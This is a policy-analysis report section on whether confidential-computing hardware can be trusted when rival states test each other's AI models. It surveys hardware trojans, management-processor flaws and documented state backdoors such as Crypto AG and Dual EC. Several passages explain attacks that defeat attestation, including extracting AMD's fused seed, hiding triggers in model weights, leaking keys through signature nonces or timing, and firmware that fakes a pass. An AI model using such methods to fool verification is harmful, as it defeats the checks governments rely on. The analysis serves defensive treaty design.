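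A chip vendor could log every device certificate, firmware hash and reference value in the same way, and verifiers could refuse any report that relied on something missing from the log. A forger would then have to publish a false certificate in order to use it. Gloria Z similarly recommends logging the software of private AI services, to prevent an operator from preparing a backdoored version for one user. With logged firmware, China would know that its test server was running the same file as thousands of banks and hospitals, and that security researchers around the world had been able to examine that file.

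A log is less useful for recognising a false certificate that has already been entered in it. Google can search for certificates that cover its own websites and pick out those it never ordered, but nobody outside Nvidia would recognise an invented GPU among millions of real ones. The parties could compare the number of certificates with production and sales records, although AMD's totals would be harder to interpret because it creates certificates on request. Alternatively, they could agree on a closed list of chips before either side announces a test, so that any later certificate would be worthless.

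The log's operator could also show one list to China and another to everyone else. To detect this, readers in several countries would have to compare their summary hashes regularly, and at least one reader should be an institution that China trusts. Even then, the log would not reveal a copied secret, which needs no new certificate, or firmware that misreported its own hash as one already in the log.

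### Changes to the silicon

An altered circuit can undermine an enclave even when the key, the firmware and the log are all in order. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) proposed a hardware trojan, or malicious change to a chip, that is especially hard to notice. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. By using the wrong type of dopant in chosen places, a factory could permanently set a transistor circuit's output to one or zero without changing the wiring or the shapes of the transistors.

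The researchers applied the idea to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator's last stage scrambles one random 128-bit number using another as the key. In the altered version, the key and all but 32 bits of the other number are constant. The output still passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the American standards institute, and the altered circuit passed the chip's built-in self-test. But 32 random bits allow only about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. An enclave that chose its encryption keys with such a generator could still send an accurate attestation. Anyone who knew the constants and had recorded the traffic could then work out the keys and decrypt the weights.

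The team claimed, in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, that its trojans would survive both detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) soon showed otherwise in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*. They polished a test chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors and photographed it with an electron microscope. The microscope's beam charges the surface, and the dopants affect how easily the charge drains away, so different types appear as lighter or darker spots. The researchers could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon. Cankaya's statement that such changes are nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy is therefore too strong, at least for older chips.

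The test chip had 180-nanometre features, which were old technology even in 2014, and inspecting it was laborious. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that the inspection could take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of wiring. Before that increase, they estimated 77 images for one encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari, so covering it once at the 77-image rate would take very roughly 100 million images. In practice, inspectors would concentrate on the circuits that handle keys, random numbers and access to memory.

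The best-known trial on newer chips looked for a different alteration, the replacement of one standard cell (a small ready-made logic circuit) with another. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how Endres Puschner and his colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with their design files in 2023. They could not alter the finished chips, so a colleague changed the design files in 40 places for the team to find. The team found 37 of the changes, including all those in the chips with 90, 65 and 40 nanometre features, and missed three in the 28 nanometre chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for analysts to check by hand.

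Three years later, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a better method and detected all of the planted changes. They also found that some cells with different functions look the same from the back of the chip. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometres, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65. Many of the pairs that looked most alike had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that inverts it.

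Dorschel and colleagues then laid out a version of Ibex, an open-source processor core, in which swapping two cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They did not manufacture it. They acknowledge that better images might distinguish the matching pairs, and designers of sensitive chips could avoid using those cells. Still, even if a vendor published its entire design, a factory employee with access to the files could compromise the chip by changing two or three cells. The H100 is made with a much more advanced process than any of the chips in these studies, and the difficulties at 28 nanometres give little reason to expect it to be easier to inspect.

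The studies of swapped cells assume that the finished design is free of trojans, and look only for changes made afterwards, at the factory or on the way to it. Dorschel and colleagues state this outright. The assumption suits a company worried about its supplier, but if Nvidia itself had put the trojan into the design, the chip would match the design files. China would have to understand the design well enough to find the trojan there, which is a far larger task than matching photographs of the chip to the design files. Becker and colleagues thought the practical obstacle for an attacker was learning how the chip works and how the manufacturer tests it, both of which a vendor already knows.

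A vendor would nevertheless have good reasons to sign a false certificate for its home state, which could take only an afternoon, rather than alter the chips. It would have to plan an alteration long before anyone knew which chips would end up in a treaty test. Unless it paid for a special batch, the same weakness would go into its other customers' machines, including its own government's. Every altered chip would also carry evidence of the change for as long as it existed.

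## Management processors inside CPUs and GPUs

Modern servers contain several management processors, which are small computers separate from the main cores. They do necessary work, such as setting up the memory and checking other firmware. Because they start before the operating system and run firmware with high privileges, a vendor that wanted a hidden way into a server could use one of them instead of adding a circuit. In 2024 a Chinese industry group pointed to one of these processors when it accused Intel of endangering China's security.

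### What the processors do

Intel has built its Management Engine, now officially the Converged Security and Management Engine, into nearly all its platforms since 2008. It is a 32-bit processor based on Intel's old 486 design, inside the chipset that connects the main processor to disks, network cards and other devices. In a white paper on the versions for PCs, Intel (2022) describes three jobs. The engine starts the hardware, which includes loading firmware into the power controller before the main processor can run. It provides security services, such as guarding the keys for disk encryption. On business PCs it also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's technicians control a computer over the network even when the computer is off but still has power.

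Much of the engine's reputation comes from AMT, which Intel does not support on servers. The security company Positive Technologies says in *Last barrier destroyed* that the engine has unrestricted access to a computer's memory. But Intel (2020) says that VT-d, which filters devices' requests to access memory, can block a compromised engine if the owner configures it properly. Even without VT-d, the engine should get only ciphertext from an enclave's memory.

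The engine also seems to play no part in attesting Intel's enclaves. It has attestation keys but uses them to attest its own services. When Intel explained a flaw that could expose those keys, it listed SGX as unaffected, except for a clock and counter service on PCs. TDX reuses SGX's attestation process, so the engine probably plays no part in attesting TDX either.

An enclave on an AMD chip depends heavily on AMD's Secure Processor. This is an ARM core on the same chip as the main cores, and it must set up the memory and load the main cores' firmware before they can start, according to Hackaday's *Reverse Engineering the AMD Secure Processor Inside the CPU* (2024). It also manages the keys that encrypt enclave memory, keeps the host's software out of the enclave, and produces the attestation reports, as Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). Malicious code on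 this one processor could therefore expose an enclave's secrets and then sign a report showing nothing wrong.

Nvidia's H100 has at least three management processors. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out their roles from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The third, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and probably signs the attestation reports. The GPU System Processor's firmware usually comes with Nvidia's driver, so a routine driver update can replace it.

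A server also has a baseboard management controller, a separate chip on the motherboard that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. Its firmware usually comes from the server's manufacturer, not from Intel, AMD or Nvidia. The controller can rewrite the flash memory from which other processors load their firmware, though it doesn't sign enclave reports. Shen and Qin used a baseboard management controller to install altered firmware on their AMD test server. Gu and colleagues also list it as a way an attacker could reach a GPU's settings.

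| Processor | When it starts | Memory it can reach | Network access | Part in enclave attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Management Engine | Before the main processor | System memory, unless VT-d blocks it | Wired and wireless on PCs, but no AMT on servers | Apparently none for SGX or TDX |
| AMD Secure Processor | Before the main cores | System memory, including the keys to enclave memory | Indirect, through software on the server | Produces and signs the reports |
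| Nvidia's three processors | In sequence when the GPU starts | The GPU's memory, including its protected region | Indirect, through the driver or baseboard controller | Produce and sign the GPU's reports |
| Baseboard management controller | When the server receives power | Flash memory holding other processors' firmware | Usually a network port of its own | None |

### Closed firmware that the owner cannot remove

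The owner of a server can replace its operating system but not the firmware of its management processors, because each processor accepts only code with the right signature. The firmware is also hard to read. Intel compressed parts of its Management Engine's code with unpublished tables, and outsiders could not analyse version 11 until researchers at Positive Technologies reconstructed the tables. Some of AMD's documentation is also secret. The *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, refers readers who want more detail to documents that AMD supplies only under a confidentiality agreement.

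AMD published part of the Secure Processor's firmware in 2023. According to Shen and Qin, the researcher Tom Dohrmann then found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing input checks. This is a good argument for publishing firmware, and it raises the concern that the unpublished part may also contain flaws.

Gu and colleagues had the same difficulty with Nvidia. They wrote a program that tried to read all of an H100's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure the chip. With the enclave switched on, 99.78% of the roughly four million reads returned zero, which suggests that Nvidia's firewall was working, but 1,042 locations still returned values. Nvidia has not publicly described most of these registers, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones mattered.

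Removing the management processors isn't an option. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, Positive Technologies explains that a computer with a recent Intel chipset cannot start without valid Management Engine firmware. Enthusiasts have written a tool that deletes most of the firmware and leaves what the computer needs to start, but some computers modified this way shut down after about 30 minutes.

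### The High Assurance Platform setting

In August 2017 three researchers at Positive Technologies, Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy, found a better way to limit Intel's Management Engine. They extracted the configuration files from software that Intel gives motherboard makers for configuring the engine. One field, marked as reserved, had the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". High Assurance Platform was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for building more trustworthy computers.

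When the researchers switched the setting on, the engine stopped responding to the operating system. Their analysis of the firmware showed that the engine still starts the hardware but then waits in a loop instead of launching its main programs, and they found no code that would let it leave the loop without a restart. The setting therefore protects against flaws in most of the engine's software, but not in the five components that run before the loop. Timothy Pearson, a firmware developer, objected on coreboot's mailing list (2017) to calling an engine in this state "disabled", because an attacker could still exploit what remained.

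Intel told Positive Technologies that it had made the change at the request of equipment manufacturers, whose customer was evaluating the NSA's programme. It added that the setting had received only limited testing and was not officially supported. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) suggested that the NSA might have wanted a way to turn off a feature it considered risky.

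This explanation fits the code, since a setting that disables the engine would be of little use for spying through it. But it also gives other governments a legitimate complaint, because Intel had prepared a protection for a customer evaluating a US government programme that ordinary owners did not know existed. The researchers also found that the setting changes something in Boot Guard, Intel's check on start-up firmware, but could not work out what.

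### Flaws that attackers could exploit

The worst known flaw in AMT, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, became public in 2017. An attacker could log in over the network by leaving the password response empty, then take full control of the computer. That November, Intel confirmed further flaws in the engine's firmware after reviewing its source code. ITPro's *Intel security flaws put laptops, servers and storage at risk of hacking* reported that these flaws could let attackers run code without the user seeing it, and this time the affected products included servers.

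A flaw from 2019 was harder to repair because it was in the hardware. For a few hundred microseconds after a reset, other components in the chipset could read and change the engine's private memory. Intel acknowledged that an attacker using this gap might obtain the engine's master key and load unauthorised firmware. It corrected the design in newer chips and issued firmware updates that block the known attacks on older ones. Intel's engine still needs repairs. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw from August 2025 that an attacker could use only after gaining privileged access to the machine, with no known exploitation.

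Flaws in AMD's Secure Processor are more serious for verification because they can make its reports worthless. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed that an attacker could install an old, vulnerable version of the firmware behind AMD's first enclaves, extract the key that signed reports, and then claim to be running any version. AMD responded with the versioned keys it uses today.

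Shen and Qin defeated this defence on AMD's Milan processors. They first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the Secure Processor. They could not read the secret seed in its fuses, but they could set more fuses, which can change from 0 to 1 but not back. In one version of the attack, they set one bit of the seed at a time, restarting the server after each and checking the key that the processor derived. The key changed if the bit had been 0 and stayed the same if it was already 1. After 256 rounds they had the whole seed and could derive every version of the chip's key.

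This procedure leaves every bit of the fused seed at 1, so the chip should no longer be able to produce its original key by itself. An inspector might notice that, but someone checking reports remotely would not. The attack requires no special equipment, only control of the server's software and firmware, which the host has. AMD replied in April 2026 that it did not need to act, because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That may satisfy a cloud customer who trusts the host, but two rival governments should probably exclude Milan processors altogether.

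Newer AMD chips have had problems too. The Secure Processor sets up a table that records which enclave owns each part of memory, and *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) showed that a malicious host could interfere during this setup. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another attack, in which the host makes the Secure Processor read out-of-date data from memory.

### China's accusation against Intel

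On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China published a long attack on Intel and called for a security review of the products Intel sells in China. CNN (2024), carrying a Reuters report, describes the association as an industry group with close ties to the Chinese state. A review could have been costly for Intel, which earned more than a quarter of its revenue in China. The year before, China's internet regulator had barred operators of key infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory chip maker.

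TrendForce's *China Cyberspace Security Association Urges Probe into Intel's Security Flaws* (2024) summarises the association's four charges as frequent vulnerabilities, poor reliability, surveillance under cover of remote management, and hidden backdoors. The association claimed that the NSA could exploit the system embedded in every Intel processor. The Chinese text, published by Kankan News, cites the AMT flaw of 2017, the High Assurance Platform setting, and hardware specialist Damien Zammit's description of the Management Engine as a backdoor. The association also complained that a December 2022 firmware update for an Intel server board contained web server software from March 2014.

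Intel replied the next day that it had always put product safety and quality first, and that it would talk to the authorities to clear up any concerns. It also mentioned its nearly 40 years in China and its compliance with local law, according to DoNews' *Accused of having product network security risks, Intel Corporation responds* (2024). Intel did not discuss the engine or the setting in the statement CNN quoted.

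Much of the association's technical evidence is sound. Intel's documents show that the engine can take control of a PC, and AMT exists to let somebody do this remotely. The flaws are also real, and the complaint about the old web server is a fair criticism of Intel's maintenance. But neither the engine's power nor its flaws show that the NSA has used it. The AMT flaw was a mistake that any attacker could have exploited, the High Assurance Platform setting turns most of the engine off, and Zammit was describing what the engine could do.

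Only one case of a possible state actor using AMT is public. In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a hacking group it called Platinum had moved files through AMT's remote-console feature, where the victim's firewall could not detect them. Security researchers have long suspected that a government backs the group. The feature worked as Intel had designed it, and nothing in the case suggests that Intel helped. The case shows that capable attackers find these processors useful, but it is far from proof that a vendor opened one to its home state.

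### What isolation would prevent

Remote control is a realistic concern in an ordinary data centre, where servers are online and administrators routinely use the baseboard controllers. Chinese regulators raised this concern about Nvidia's H20 chip. Governments could run a test between them under much stricter conditions, with the server in a shielded room in a third country, no network connection, and both sides controlling what enters and leaves. Nobody in Washington could then send the server a command while it was running.

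A command could still arrive with the test material. When China tests an American model, the American developer has to supply the weights, which may fill hundreds of gigabytes. The developer could hide a sequence of numbers among them that tampered GPU firmware would treat as a command. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, since the GPU has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and China couldn't search for the sequence because the weights are secret. When the United States tests a Chinese model, it could likewise hide a command in its secret test questions.

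Secrets would be harder to extract, but an attacker may need to extract very little. Suppose that a Chinese model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and that tampered firmware can signal one bit per second to an accomplice, perhaps by slightly delaying some operations. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's timing already reveals something about the size of large memory transfers to the host. At one bit per second, leaking the weights would take about 127,000 years, but leaking the 256-bit key that decrypts them would take just over four minutes. If the United States had kept a copy of the encrypted weights, the key would be enough to read them. China should therefore make sure that no one else keeps a copy of the encrypted file.

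The signed report could also leak secrets. AMD's chips sign with a method called ECDSA, which uses a new random number for each signature. Cryptographers have known for decades that a dishonest signer can replace this number with a hidden message, which anyone who has the signing key can recover. The number in an AMD signature is long enough to hold a 256-bit key, and AMD can probably recreate its chips' signing keys. A report signed after the Chinese developer had released its decryption key could therefore carry that key out of the room. The parties could prevent this by taking out only the pass or fail result and leaving the signed report inside. They would also have to keep or destroy the server's storage, including the flash memory, since firmware could save a secret there for someone to collect later.

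Isolating a chip does not protect against firmware that already contains its instructions. A vendor could program the chip to recognise the agreed testing program by its hash and report a pass whenever that program ran. The chip would need no outside command, and only the test result, which both sides are waiting for, would have to leave the room. AMD's and Nvidia's management processors are better placed to do this than Intel's Management Engine because they produce the reports.

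The parties could make such a falsification harder by fixing the firmware version before anyone writes the testing program, so that the firmware could not contain the program's hash. The vendor would then need a different trigger, such as a date or a pattern in the weights. It would also have to guess how the test would work, because it could not correct the firmware once the server was in the room.

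## The record of state backdoors in commercial equipment

Governments have used commercial suppliers to obtain other countries' secrets since at least the 1950s. Documents and official findings show that the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and that the NSA opened network equipment on its way to customers. They also make it very likely that the NSA planted a weakness in a random-number standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. The evidence about chips is thinner. Researchers found an undocumented function in a chip from the American company Actel, but its maker disputes what the function could do. Bloomberg's reports of spy chips on Supermicro servers, and American claims about the Chinese company Huawei, have not come with proof that outsiders can check.

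### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, had dinner in Washington with a representative of US intelligence and reportedly laid the basis for what the National Security Archive (2020) calls a "gentlemen's understanding". According to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, the terms were that Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved, and the United States would pay him for the lost sales.

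At that stage the company was only withholding good machines, but in 1967 it began selling weakened ones with the H-460, an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller 2020), the original version of the Post article, explains the method from a classified CIA history. A cipher machine scrambles a message with a long stream of random-looking characters. The NSA's mathematicians made the stream look endless, but it repeated itself soon enough for their computers to find the pattern. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the flaw sometimes cut the time needed to break them from months to seconds. Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everybody else.

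In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, bought Crypto AG for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a law firm in Liechtenstein. One member of the new board and the chief executive of the late 1970s knew who the owners were. The engineers did not, and some kept repairing the deliberate flaws in the company's machines. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, because an engineer named Peter Frutiger had apparently fixed the Syrian machines without permission. The company fired him. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, later designed an algorithm so strong that managers stopped production after 50 machines and sold those to banks.

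Crypto AG's owners had two rules for a rigged algorithm, according to the BND's history. The rigging had to escape the usual statistical tests, and if someone did find it, it had to pass for a programming or human error. The second rule worked in 1982, when Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had exposed its messages during the Falklands War. A mathematician whom the CIA had placed in the company flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying the machines. An enclave vendor could likewise pass off a flaw planted in its firmware as a mistake.

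Suspicions about Crypto became public long before proof did. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, former employees spoke on Swiss television in 1994, and the Baltimore Sun described part of the NSA's role in 1995. At least six countries then cancelled or suspended contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The BND sold its share in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. The Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published the story in February 2020, 53 years after the H-460 went on sale.

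The GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, establishes the main facts beyond reasonable doubt. The committee obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was genuine, though it found some of the details about Switzerland wrong. It also confirmed from Swiss files that American and German intelligence had owned Crypto AG and that the company had exported machines with weak encryption. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known this since the autumn of 1993. When the Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind it. The police closed the case without learning who the owners were.

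The committee warned that foreign intelligence services may want to use Swiss companies as cover because those companies benefit abroad from the country's neutral image. A vendor of treaty hardware would therefore not reassure China merely by being in a neutral country. The committee also thought that Switzerland's own Crypto machines had been sound, partly because Swiss officials could examine them and influence their design. It believed that officials could do this only with suppliers who develop and build in Switzerland, and concluded that the government could not responsibly buy encryption from abroad.

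The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they suspected its ties to the West. This protected their own messages, but the CIA history suggests that American spies learned a good deal from other countries' messages about them.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and RSA

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and most programmers take the method for producing them from a published standard. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) was one of four methods in a standard that NIST issued in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace its design to the NSA in *Dual EC*, using emails and public statements from NIST's staff.

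The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. The multiplication is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is impractical. The generator holds a secret number s, which it uses to produce an output and then to compute a new value of s.

1. It computes sQ, takes the point's horizontal coordinate, drops the top 16 bits and releases the rest as random output.
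2. It computes sP, and the horizontal coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, one of which gives the point sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives dsQ = sP, which contains the generator's next secret. They can then calculate every number the generator will produce, including those that become encryption keys, although anyone who doesn't know d still finds the output unpredictable enough to use.

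The number d exists because the points are mathematically related, but it is not known whether the NSA kept it. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the standards committee, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q in a way that would have made d hard for anyone to know, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. According to Kelsey, the NSA later said that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and that other users could reasonably generate their own.

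Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in August 2007, 14 months after NIST published the standard. NIST kept Dual EC, saying it had no evidence that anyone possessed the secret numbers. In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, including classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and removed it from the standard. Nobody has published the secret number d, so the case falls slightly short of mathematical proof. But an innocent explanation would have to account for the emails, the memos and the NSA's resistance to a safer choice of Q.

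The case also shows how a weakness can spread through companies that did not design it. RSA Security, an American company, made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, a package of encryption software that other companies built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator, and said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. The payment is good evidence that the NSA wanted RSA to use Dual EC, but RSA's managers may not have known why.

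Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* reports that how easily the weakness could be exploited differed between the software of RSA, Microsoft and the open-source project OpenSSL, because the programs reveal different amounts of random output and some contained errors. According to Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, the original standard made an attack difficult if the user mixed in extra data with each request. A revision nine months later removed this obstacle.

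### How intruders changed the lock at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls with its own Q. Juniper's design passed the output through a second generator to hide it from attackers, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced its Q with another, presumably one for which they knew d. Juniper then distributed the altered software to its customers as an ordinary release.

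Juniper found the change and announced it in December 2015, about three years after it was made. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) describes two weaknesses created by the unauthorised code. One let an outsider log in remotely as an administrator. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on a virtual private network, the encrypted link between a company's offices. This second weakness required only a different constant, with no new instructions in the program. Juniper did not explain this, but outside specialists worked it out from the repair. The trade magazine CIO reports that they noticed a value changing back to an earlier one, and that the German researcher Ralf-Philipp Weinmann identified that value as the constant Q.

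Juniper is the best documented example of an infiltrated vendor. It has not publicly named the intruders, but Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in the company's investigation had linked them to a hacking group associated with the Chinese government. If that is right, China took over a weakness that probably originated with the NSA, in equipment that American agencies also used. The United States therefore cannot assume that American vendors are safe either.

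### Equipment intercepted on its way to the customer

An intelligence agency can also install a backdoor without the vendor's involvement. Der Spiegel reported in December 2013, based on internal NSA documents, that the agency diverted shipments of computers and network equipment. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA newsletter article from June 2010 that described the practice in more detail. According to the article, staff took the parcels to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the NSA, repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph in the article shows people opening a box with the logo of Cisco, another American network company. A longer copy of the article, published later, names Syria's state telecommunications company as one target.

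Cisco denied any part in this, and its chief executive complained in a letter to President Obama. Nothing in the documents contradicts its denial. The public learned of the practice at least three and a half years after it began, and only because Snowden had copied the files.

Interception would be harder to use against an enclave than against a router of that period, because an Nvidia GPU rejects firmware that Nvidia has not signed. An agency that intercepted the server would therefore want Nvidia's signing key or a flaw in the signed firmware, so better protection against interception makes the vendor's keys more valuable to steal. The agency could also tamper with another part of the server, such as the baseboard management controller.

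### Clipper, an announced access scheme

In April 1993 the White House proposed an encryption chip for telephones, called Clipper, with built-in access for the police. The government disclosed this access from the start, so it was not a hidden backdoor, but Clipper still shows what a government-designed chip with a retained secret looks like.

The NSA designed the encryption method, and each chip contained its own secret key. The manufacturing process split a copy of that key into two halves, one for each of two government agencies to hold. During a call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. An investigator with legal authority could collect both halves from the agencies, reconstruct the chip's key and decrypt the call.

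In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could prevent investigators from decrypting calls made with the Clipper chip. The receiving chip used a checksum of only 16 bits to check the block of data that gave investigators access, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The chips would then encrypt the call, but investigators could not use the block to decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

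AMD can probably recreate the secrets in its server processors to certify them, which would give it a technical power similar to that of the two agencies that held copies of Clipper's keys. But in 1993 the American government told users that the copies existed and split each one between the two agencies. AMD's public specifications neither disclose any copies of its processors' secrets nor provide for dividing them between holders.

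### Actel's undocumented function

The strongest technical claim about a backdoor in a commercial chip dates from 2012. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs examined Actel's ProASIC3, a chip that engineers can configure to act as many different circuits. Industrial and military equipment used it, and Actel advertised the chip's protection against copying.

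The researchers sent commands to the chip's test port and analysed tiny variations in its power consumption. They found undocumented commands and extracted a key that unlocked them. They said an attacker with the key could read the customer's design, change it or disable the chip's protections. The researchers said the function was part of Actel's own design, although some early press coverage blamed China.

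Microsemi, which had bought Actel in 2010, replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass customers' security. It said the function was for internal factory tests and fault analysis, and that it disabled the function in every chip it shipped. Other security specialists thought this plausible, because many chips contain test circuits that their makers would rather not document.

Both sides agree that the vendor put the circuits in the chips, but they disagree about whether the function worked in chips sold to customers and whether it should be called a backdoor. No public evidence connects the function to a government. ProASIC3 chips had been on sale for about seven years before researchers reported the circuits, even though they could buy as many samples as they liked and the chips are far simpler than an H100.

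### Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a Chinese military unit had placed tiny chips on server motherboards from Supermicro, an American company whose subcontractors assembled the boards in China. The chips supposedly communicated with the baseboard management controller and could let outsiders alter the server's software. Bloomberg cited 17 sources, most of them anonymous, and said that nearly 30 companies had received the boards, including Apple and Amazon, and that those two had found the chips in 2015. It did not claim that Supermicro had known about the chips.

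Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon. Supermicro hired an outside company to inspect its boards, and the company found no malicious hardware. In 2021 Bloomberg published a longer account, in which several former officials spoke on the record about warnings they had received. Supermicro also rejected that account.

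Engineers have since built working demonstrations of such an implant, so it is feasible. But eight years after the first report, nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, although Bloomberg's account implied that many companies had owned them. The boards' existence should have been easier to prove than the copying of a key, because so many people could have photographed or kept one. The story is therefore weak evidence that the attack happened. Even if it did, an intruder in the baseboard management controller would need some other flaw to forge an enclave's report.

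### Huawei and the British evaluation centre

American officials have warned for more than a decade that China could use Huawei's network equipment for spying. In February 2020 they told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that operators must provide for lawful police interception. They did not publish their evidence, and Huawei denied the claim. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Australian officials had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. Huawei denied that too. Outsiders still cannot check either claim.

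Britain could examine Huawei's equipment more closely than most countries could. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded an evaluation centre in Banbury that could read its source code. The centre's staff held British security clearances, and a board led by British officials oversaw their work. The centre found many serious flaws, and in 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks. It also reported that British cyber security officials did not think the flaws came from interference by the Chinese state.

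The centre's most awkward problem was matching source code to products. Huawei's build process was so inconsistent that, for years, the centre could not confirm that the code its staff had read would produce the software running in British networks. The centre's findings count against the claim that Huawei's flaws were deliberate, but they do not rule out a backdoor in software that the centre could not match to the source code. The British government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks in July 2020, after new American restrictions on the company's chip supply made its future products harder to assess.

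Documents from Snowden establish a different operation, in which Huawei was the target. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in March 2014 that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military, and to learn how to exploit its equipment in countries that would not buy American products. A Chinese enclave vendor could be targeted in the same way.

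### What the cases have in common

| Case | Strength of evidence | Mechanism | Did the vendor know? | Time before exposure | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Established | Weak encryption in selected machines | Owners and a few managers | 28 years to detailed press reports, 53 to the CIA history | Journalists with the CIA and BND histories |
| Dual EC and RSA | Strongly documented, but RSA's knowledge is disputed | Predictable random numbers | RSA denies it | 1 year to a public warning, 7 to the documents | Microsoft researchers, then Snowden |
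| Juniper | Established, but the culprit is unconfirmed | Replaced constant and a hidden login | Apparently not | About 3 years | Juniper, then outside researchers |
| Intercepted shipments | Established | Implants added in transit | Apparently not | At least 3½ years | Snowden |
| Clipper | Openly declared | Copies of each chip's key | Yes | None | The US government |
| Actel | Function found, purpose disputed | Undocumented test commands | Yes, as a test facility | About 7 years | Academic and private researchers |
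| Supermicro | Alleged without public proof | Extra chip on the motherboard | Not alleged | 3 years from the alleged discovery | Bloomberg |
| Huawei | Alleged without public proof | Access through interception interfaces or updates | Huawei denies it | No confirmed backdoor | American and Australian officials |

States have put backdoors in trusted suppliers' equipment for decades, both with and without the vendor's help. Most documented cases are American, partly because of which files reached journalists. China has had no disclosure on the scale of Snowden's, so the lack of comparable Chinese documents is weak evidence about Chinese practice.

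Customers rarely exposed an operation by inspecting what they had bought. Argentina and Iran both suspected their Crypto machines and went on using them. Proof came from insiders' documents, from researchers who could study a published standard, or from the vendor's own review. These sources are little help to a government that must decide before a test whether to trust a particular chip.

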